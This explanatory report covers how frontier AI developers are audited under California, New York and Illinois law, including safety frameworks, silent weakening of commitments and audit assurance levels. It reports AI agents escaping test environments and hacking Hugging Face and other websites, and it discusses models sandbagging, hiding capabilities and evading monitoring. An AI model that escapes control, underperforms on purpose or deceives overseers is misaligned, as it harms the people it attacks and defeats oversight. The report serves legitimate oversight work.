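# Auditing frontier AI developers and responding when they depart from expected behaviour

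## What "trust but verify" means for frontier AI

"Trust but verify" is an approach to regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company designs and discloses its own practices for managing severe risks, and governments and independent experts check those disclosures. Lawmakers are mainly concerned about AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks carried out without human supervision, and models escaping their developers' control. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws based on such disclosures, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

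The phrase is best known from arms control. In *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Reagan (1987) quoted it to Mikhail Gorbachev as a Russian maxim, then praised the treaty's on-site inspections.

### Why a developer's word is necessary and insufficient

A frontier developer knows what data went into a model, how the model behaved in safety tests, and which safeguards the company considered and dropped, but hardly anyone outside the company does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for a model's effects once people are using it. Governments need developers' expertise to write well-informed rules, but if they simply accepted the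 developers' account, they would be relying on companies with a large financial stake in the outcome.

The tobacco and oil industries illustrate the second danger. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and it took decades of litigation to bring the evidence out. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which published safety frameworks before any law required it. They conclude only that disclosure by itself did not stop companies from distorting the evidence, and that someone independent has to check.

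Even developers acting in good faith can miss safety problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers cannot foresee every way their systems might cause harm, and that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early when a launch date is close. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models before release, have already found safety problems that developers then fixed. Publishing everything would be a poor substitute for giving outside testers access, since some details of a safeguard would help an attacker, others are legitimate trade secrets, and many mean little to non-specialists.

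### From a vetoed bill to the California report

California took up the idea after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to keep the ability to switch off models under their direct control. The bill also contained a section on third-party audits.

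Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. But he also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which left open what the state should do in the meantime.

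To answer that, Newsom asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group. In the group's report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill and offered principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" Under these principles, developers should publish more about their safety practices, and third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events should be used to test or supplement what they publish.

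The legislature turned much of this into law within months. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure, and its provisions for verification fared worse in the legislative process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, records that they met opponents' concerns partly by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. That omission is the main complaint in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that the law binds companies to their own commitments but leaves enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This description of the statute seems largely right. Developers must send the state certain reports, but no outsider routinely checks them. Wiener expects the audits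 to come back at some point, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), which covered his remarks at a conference. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, one on standards for the organisations that would do the checking and one creating a registry of evaluators.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how to make the approach work in practice. Ziosi wrote the report with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Published in November 2026, it covers choices that the statute leaves unsettled, including which companies to cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment.

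### The evidence dilemma

Both reports address a problem of timing that Bommasani and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If policymakers act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Ziosi and the Carnegie co-authors add that premature rules can become entrenched even if they are mistaken.

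The early internet shows how waiting can make security problems harder to fix. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student's runaway program compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. The student was convicted, but the weaknesses remained and were very hard to remove by the time the network had become commercial.

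Someone can accept that safeguards are missing and still reasonably think that a bad rule would be worse than none for now. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes the existing arrangement as "faith in the frontier labs" and lists what it lacks, including any security standards for the models or the data centres. Ball still opposed imposing such standards at that point because he doubted that policymakers could design them well.

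Trust but verify is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Officials require each company to explain which safety tests it runs, and they collect reports of what goes wrong. They can then use the results to write better rules later, without having to decide now which tests every company should run. How well this works depends on how fast the evidence arrives compared with how fast the technology advances. Between the 2024 veto and the June 2025 report, OpenAI's own assessments put its models at medium risk on weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, and Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors had written that models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into external databases. But California's first public summary of the incidents developers have reported is not due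 until 2027.

The main alternatives use blunter rules for when to intervene. Under self-regulation, companies both set the standards and judge whether they have met them. Under licensing, a developer may not release a covered model until a government body has approved it. A halt would stop the development of more capable models for a fixed period or until researchers could show that going further was safe. Self-regulation risks intervening too late, while licensing and a halt carry more risk of intervening too early. A government could also combine approaches, for example by requiring disclosure from every frontier developer and reserving approval for a few especially dangerous capabilities.

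### Four steps, and the terms that go with them

Whatever the details of a particular law, checking a developer involves four steps:

1. Someone states an expectation, in a law, in the company's safety framework or in published test results.
2. Someone gathers evidence about what the company and its models do.
3. Someone compares the evidence with the expectation.
4. If the two differ, someone responds.

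Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that crosses a threshold until stronger safeguards are ready. An assessor could use evidence such as test logs, release dates and staff interviews to check whether the developer ran the tests before the release and whether the model crossed the threshold. The response might be a request for more information, an order to repeat the tests or, at its most severe, withdrawal of the model.

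Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors have done little checking of specific claims, partly because companies have made few claims specific enough to check. Safety frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe the effectiveness of safeguards vaguely. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards, even an assessor with access to all its files has no clear standard to judge those safeguards against.

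The same paper defines terms for the second and third steps. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the weapons test took place before release. *Evaluation* means measuring or analysing what a model, system or organisation can do or tends to do. This includes the weapons test itself and a study of how the company makes safety decisions. In an *audit* of a frontier developer, an outside party does both, following a systematic procedure and using non-public information. A university researcher who probes a public chatbot is therefore evaluating a model, not auditing its developer. The distinction matters when a company announces that outsiders have "tested" its model, because such a test may provide no evidence about whether the company keeps its promises.

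### Which companies count

The word "frontier" also needs a boundary. Brundage and colleagues draw it by capability: a system is at the frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best available. That follows the risk closely, but a company may not know in advance on which side of the line it will fall. Legislators have preferred quantities that are easier to count. The text of the Californian statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains two thresholds:

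| Legal term | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Basic disclosures for each new model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | A published safety framework, which the company must follow |

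Each of the 10^26 operations is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Later rounds of training count towards the total, but the computing power a model uses to answer questions does not. Developers now get better results by using more computing power at that stage, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the legal threshold.

The revenue test has a different weakness. A well-funded laboratory with a very powerful model and few paying customers could escape the duty to publish a framework. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a company's properties because they can miss important players, and considered training compute the most attractive option, according to a summary on the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech. California's legislators used revenue anyway, to spare smaller firms, and raised the figure from $100 million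 to $500 million while the bill was under debate. They expected the definitions to become outdated, so they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

### Four ways to depart from expectations

A deviation occurs when a developer or its model departs from what the law, the safety framework or earlier test results led others to expect. The term covers four different situations, and an auditor needs to look for all of them.

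In the simplest case, a company breaks its own framework. Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases its model on schedule with the weapons tests half finished. Comparing the release date with the date the tests were finished would reveal this. In California it would also break the law, which requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

A company can also weaken the framework quietly. It might raise the threshold that triggers stronger safeguards shortly before a new model is due to cross it, then follow the revised text exactly. An auditor who had only the current version would find perfect compliance. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may still lower its standards if it does so openly, and whether anyone objects depends on who reads the published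 changes.

Misstating the facts is a separate problem, because a developer can act acceptably and still describe its actions falsely. For example, it might announce that independent experts had tested its safeguards when they had seen only an earlier version of the model. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. To apply that exception, an investigator has to find out what people inside the company knew at the time, which the published documents don't show.

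The hardest case is a model that behaves unexpectedly although the company followed its rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI agents that attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability in 2026. The developer may or may not have followed its own procedures in each case. If it did, punishing it makes little sense, because the fault lies in the procedures or the predictions behind them, and the useful response is to change those. The developer may not even have to report the event, because most of the critical safety incidents reportable under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and a break-in that hurt nobody would probably fall outside the definition. But if the developer learns what its model did and still tells customers that the model stays within its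 limits, it is misstating the facts.

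## What developers promise and must disclose

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Twelve developers published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change over time. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commits to testing whether a model has crossed them, and states what it will do if one has.

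When the frameworks were purely voluntary, a company that ignored its own mostly risked bad publicity. State laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and be truthful about whether they are following it. Legislators made each company's own framework the safety standard rather than writing one themselves, so a regulator can check whether the company did what it wrote.

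Whether a developer has broken a commitment depends heavily on the wording. Zhu ranks commitments by strength, from "must" and "will", through "intend to" and "aim to", down to "may" and "could". A company that skips a test before release has broken its commitment if it wrote that it *will* run the test, but not if it wrote that it *may*.

### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a third frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, with support from both safety advocates and parts of the industry. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because they are so similar.

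All three require a large frontier developer to cover the same ten topics in its framework. These include how it sets and tests capability thresholds, which safeguards follow from the results, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models used inside the company. The duty is to describe an approach to each topic, and the laws set no minimum for how cautious that approach must be. The wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding than California's, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has some additions of its own:

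| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the developer must describe | How it "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Who receives summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
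| Who decides on a schedule other than quarterly | The developer, if the schedule is reasonable | The developer and the office must agree | The developer proposes, the agency must agree |
| Format of published risk summaries | Not specified | Not specified | Machine-readable |

New York's "in detail" could matter if officials use it to reject a vague framework.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic information, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large ones must also summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put this information in the system card, the technical document that many already publish with a model.

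A company has some influence over when it owes a report, because its own framework defines when a model counts as substantially modified. The duty also applies only once the company makes the model available to outsiders, so a model that only employees use needs no public report, however capable it is.

For models used internally, the states rely on confidential summaries. Every three months, or on another schedule, a large developer sends officials a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests. A developer that did little assessment would not have much to report, but its framework must still explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

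The text of SB 53 in AGORA doesn't limit the ban on materially false or misleading statements to the required documents, so a press release or an interview could count. Frontier developers of any size may not misstate the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks, and large ones may not misstate how well they follow their frameworks. A large developer that skipped a promised test would have broken its framework, and if it then announced that it had run the test, it would probably have broken the ban as well. New York and Illinois have the same good-faith exception as California.

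### How the EU Code differs

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework and assess it at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, they must also send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. California requires only a justification, which explains why the framework changed.

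The Code also requires signatories to give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a covered model on the European market. The report must describe the risks the signatory assessed, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for going ahead. The American transparency report is similar, but the state laws require developers to publish most of the material on their websites. Under the Code, signatories send the full documents to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where these would help people assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office should therefore know more than a reader in California does, but outsiders have less material to check its judgement.

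### One clause, and the evidence needed to check it

A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company kept a promise. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the framework requires special safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for this risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the required safeguards, violating both its own framework and SB 53.

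OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause. In its view, the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work on long tasks without human direction. But the company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

The cybersecurity rating is public, so the first difficulty for an outside assessor trying to settle this would be determining what the clause means. The assessor would want to see earlier drafts, internal guidance and any record of how staff understood the clause before they decided to release the model. An interpretation that OpenAI published alongside the model is weaker evidence, because by then the company had a reason to prefer it.

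If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI kept its promise only if the safeguards were running on the release date. To check this, an assessor would need a list of the safeguards, the monitoring system's settings and logs from before the release. On OpenAI's reading, the assessor would also need to know how much autonomy counts as long-range, how staff tested for it and what they found. If the model fell short of that level, OpenAI would have kept its promise even with no special safeguards. If nobody had set a level, no test result could show whether OpenAI kept its promise. Most of this evidence would be inside the company.

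The argument resumed after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, which work against their developers' intentions, when it used models internally on a large scale.

### Other allegations against OpenAI

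In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI. It alleged that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to check than the February complaint, because anyone can see whether the assessments are on the website. The remaining question is whether the commitment covered these models.

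California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance. The complaint alleges that about 700 autonomous agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

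In part of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during testing while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. To prove this, the state would have to compare those assurances with OpenAI's monitoring records and show what staff knew.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to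 the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively.

All of these remain allegations. No court has ruled on the suit, and no authority appears to have publicly found that any developer has broken its own framework under SB 53.

### Thresholds that nobody can test

The February dispute was about an unclear condition, but in other cases the threshold itself is too vague to test. In one version of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that speed up AI research to a pace "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". An assessor could at least try to apply this by estimating the rate of progress in those years and checking whether it had doubled. In the next version, the wording became "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure or baseline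 period. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu found that thresholds repeatedly lost numbers in this way.

Promises about what a developer will do after a test can soften in the same way. One developer originally wrote that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. It later revised this to say that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". An assessor could have checked the original promise against red-teaming records, but the revised wording lets the company decide whether an update is needed.

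Companies can also tie their promises to their competitors' behaviour. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. This is defensible because one company's restraint may do little good once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. But an assessor then needs evidence about the competitor's safeguards as well as OpenAI's, and a careless release by one company can lower the standard for another.

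Writing the thresholds into law would take this discretion away from companies, but legislators would have to choose numbers for capabilities that researchers are still learning to measure. A regulator could instead let developers set their own thresholds but require them to specify a test, a result and a consequence for each one.

### How often developers weaken their promises without saying so

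The *Silent Revision* study, from September 2026, tried to measure quiet revision. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and each company's account of its changes. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

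For eight of the revisions, the company had published a changelog or announcement that Zhu could compare with the text. These eight contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account told a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something about the commitment, or its general type, had changed | 134 | 34% |
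| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The study's headline figure, that 64% of material changes were "silent", adds the last two rows together. The stricter definition makes sense for an auditor, who needs to know which promise changed and in which direction, but in everyday English "silent" fits the 30% better. The rates also depend on how changes are counted. When Zhu grouped them by section of the document, the 64% fell to 49% and the 30% to 20%.

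Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the looser definition, the figures were about 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the staff who write a changelog may just be keen to describe what is new.

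The largest revision in the sample was Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with 86 material changes. Anthropic explained why it had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, but left out of its explanation that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer that has published redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu excluded those five revisions from the headline rate, which would otherwise have been lower.

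At the other extreme, Zhu found no explanation for any of xAI's four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes and came after California's SB 53 began requiring developers to justify material modifications. Whether xAI had to justify its changes under the law depends on whether it met the revenue threshold and on how the state interprets "material", which the law doesn't define.

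The study's main weakness is that no second person independently checked the coding. A Claude model helped with the first round, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. The later checks also used Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the sample. The codes from those checks mostly matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and which way it went. They matched less often on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, and the difference between the 64% and 30% figures depends on that distinction. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is therefore more reliable than the exact rate of unannounced changes.

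Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to their frameworks and its direction. A redline comparing the old and new versions would meet that duty, although readers would still have to pick out the important edits themselves. Adding this duty to both SB 53 and the EU Code looks like an easy improvement, because a company revising its framework already has both versions.

### What outsiders can do with published documents

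Even complete and honest publication would leave gaps, because the state laws let developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator may be able to obtain the removed text. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the auditors will also have access to the unredacted text.

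The unredacted parts still need expert readers. Anthropic's account of its version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet someone who read all of it would have missed most of the material changes or learned of them only in general terms. Similarly, if a company's summary of test results reports that a model stayed below a threshold, readers have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and a short summary may not include enough information to tell.

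Yet outsiders have already learned a lot from public documents. The Midas Project made both of its complaints by comparing what OpenAI had published with what it had promised, and the company then admitted to journalists that one clause was ambiguous. The group also keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Other researchers have scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, so readers can compare developers. If these documents went only to a regulator, outsiders could not notice problems that the regulator had missed or chosen not to pursue.

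This kind of scrutiny works only while the old versions remain available. Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive, and found nine cases in which a company had replaced a document without changing its web address or version label. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a detailed changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changes it lists.

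## How an outside audit works and how much confidence it gives

An auditor can ask for things that readers of published documents never see, such as test logs, earlier drafts of a framework and an interview with the person who approved a release. Confidence in the result depends on how much the company shares and how much of it the auditor checks. Brundage and colleagues propose a procedure for these audits and a scale for grading them. They draw on financial auditing, aviation and penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its computer systems. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist for frontier AI, although a few early reviews met their lowest grade.

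### From the contract to the published report

The developer in the earlier example promised to test whether each new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. An auditor wants to know whether it kept that promise for its latest release.

The auditor and the company first agree on scope and criteria. The scope is the list of risks, systems and parts of the company that the audit covers, and the criteria define what counts as a pass. Most of the criteria come from the company's own framework, and the auditor can add legal duties and industry practice. No detailed, generally accepted criteria exist for frontier AI, so the auditor will have to settle some points alone, such as how much biology a "novice" knows. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the questions, measurements and pass marks before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to justify passing a borderline result afterwards.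 The scope should be more flexible, so that the auditor can follow up if, for example, an interview reveals that the company skipped the same test on a second model.

A written agreement then sets out what the auditor may examine, how to store it and who settles disputes. For the most sensitive material, the company might have the auditor work at its offices or on monitored laptops, or show certain files to only a few members of the audit team. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. The auditor's material also needs protection, because a company that could watch the tests might train its next model on the questions, and the tests would then measure memorisation. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that hides each side's material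 from the other, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

The auditor then reruns a sample of the company's own tests. If the company reported that its model fell well below the weapons threshold but the rerun lands close to it, the company may have made a mistake, or it may have run the test several times and reported the most convenient result. A rerun can't show that the test was good, so the auditor also asks its own questions and has specialists try to bypass the safeguards. It should also confirm that the model it received is the one customers use.

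Internal records show what people did with the results. Release checklists, minutes and logs of concerns that staff raised with managers could establish whether anyone read the weapons results before the launch. Interviews help the auditor interpret these records. An engineer might mention, for example, that someone ticked every box on the release checklist the week after the launch. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

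The company then reads a draft. It can correct factual errors and point to evidence the auditor missed, but it also benefits from softer conclusions. If the auditor records each objection and its own reply, anyone who later reviews the audit can see whether the company put undue pressure on the auditor.

The full report goes to the board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary. If the company writes the summary itself, the auditor should confirm in writing that it is fair. Every version should state what the audit left out and why. A reader would draw very different conclusions if the auditor ran out of time to examine internal models than if the company refused to show them.

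### What black-box, gray-box and white-box access reveal

Assessors describe access to a model as black-box, gray-box or white-box, depending on how much of its inner workings they can examine.

With **black-box** access, an auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. This is enough to show whether the model gives dangerous advice on request and how easily a user can persuade it to comply. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because the model might lack the knowledge, or a separate filter might have blocked a usable answer that an attacker could get by bypassing the filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose broader black-box access for their lowest level of audit, letting the auditor switch the filters off, compare several versions of the model, and see its written reasoning and the scores from which it picks each word. In late 2025 most outside evaluators had only the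 access that ordinary users get.

**Gray-box** access gives the auditor partial internal access. The auditor can remove every safeguard to find out how much harm the model could do if they failed. The auditor also sees samples of the training and testing logs, which help in checking whether the company ran the tests it reported. Some access to the model's internal activity may help the auditor detect if the model underperforms on purpose.

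With **white-box** access, the auditor gets the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can observe its internal activity as it answers. The auditor can also train the model further, for example on laboratory protocols, as someone who stole the weights could. This can show whether a low score on the weapons test reflected a lack of ability or just poor questioning.

Access to a model tells an auditor little about the organisation. An auditor with the complete weights might still not know whether executives overruled the safety team, so the proposal pairs each kind of model access with access to records and people.

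### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on an audit's time, access and methods. Each level expresses how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, whether favourable or not, so an audit at the third level could establish very firmly that a company's safeguards are poor.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
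|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to versions of one system, plus limited internal information | Gray-box access to key systems, plus safety documents, decision records, computing records and staff | White-box access to all models, plus authority to examine any system or decision | Full access for several separate teams, including to hardware and buildings at short notice |
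| Methods | The auditor's own tests, limited attacks on safeguards, document review, a few interviews | Reruns of a sample of company tests, extensive attacks on safeguards, checks that tested and deployed models match | Continuous automated monitoring, study of models' inner workings, review of major decisions as they happen | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence, selective reporting of results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
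| Cannot rule out | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |
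| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain and the dates for the top two levels as uncertain. It recommends that every frontier developer have at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading companies move up to AAL-2 soon.

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. It might well catch a company that ran the weapons test three times and reported only the best result. A company that falsified its logs, or left a whole model off the list it gave the auditor, would have a good chance of going undetected.

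The public may not understand this limit. Financial auditors have struggled for years with an "expectations gap," in which many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise less than that. If a frontier developer advertised a clean AAL-1 audit, people would be likely to misunderstand it in the same way, so anyone who publishes the conclusion needs to state the level next to it.

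AAL-3 adds compute accounting, in which auditors track how much computing power the company has and how it is used, to look for activity the company hasn't disclosed. If thousands of chips were busy for a month and no declared project explains why, the auditors can ask what the chips were used for. AAL-4 is for situations where AAL-3 is not enough because a well-resourced company or government might tamper with the monitoring. Its intended uses include checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

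By late 2026, published audits had clearly reached only AAL-1. One of the first that Brundage and colleagues place at that level is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report, along with other material. Wider assessments are still rare. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on the abilities of particular models but only two broader risk assessment exercises, both from 2026. No assessor appears to have publicly claimed AAL-2, although the date by which Brundage and colleagues thought it would be feasible has passed.

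### How a sound finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

Companies run many models at once. Besides the flagship chatbot, these may include research prototypes, early versions for business partners, versions with different guardrails for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship is the most visible and may also be the best behaved, so a good audit result for it might not hold for the others.

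A model's behaviour also depends on its configuration. If the company edits the model's standing instructions, loosens a filter or connects it to a search engine, the risk changes even though the model itself is the same. Sometimes the setup the auditor tested never quite matched the product.

Testing a model alone can lead auditors to the wrong conclusion about the risk of the system that uses it. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a complete attack program yet supply harmless-looking pieces of it in separate conversations, for another program to assemble. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

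A developer may secure its product well, with logins, limits on how fast customers can send requests and monitoring for abuse, but leave the servers that store the model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the product's safeguards. Thieves have already stolen intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should aim to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Such an audit is expensive, and a narrower one may still be worth having if the auditors state clearly in the report what they didn't cover.

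### A chatbot cleared in March

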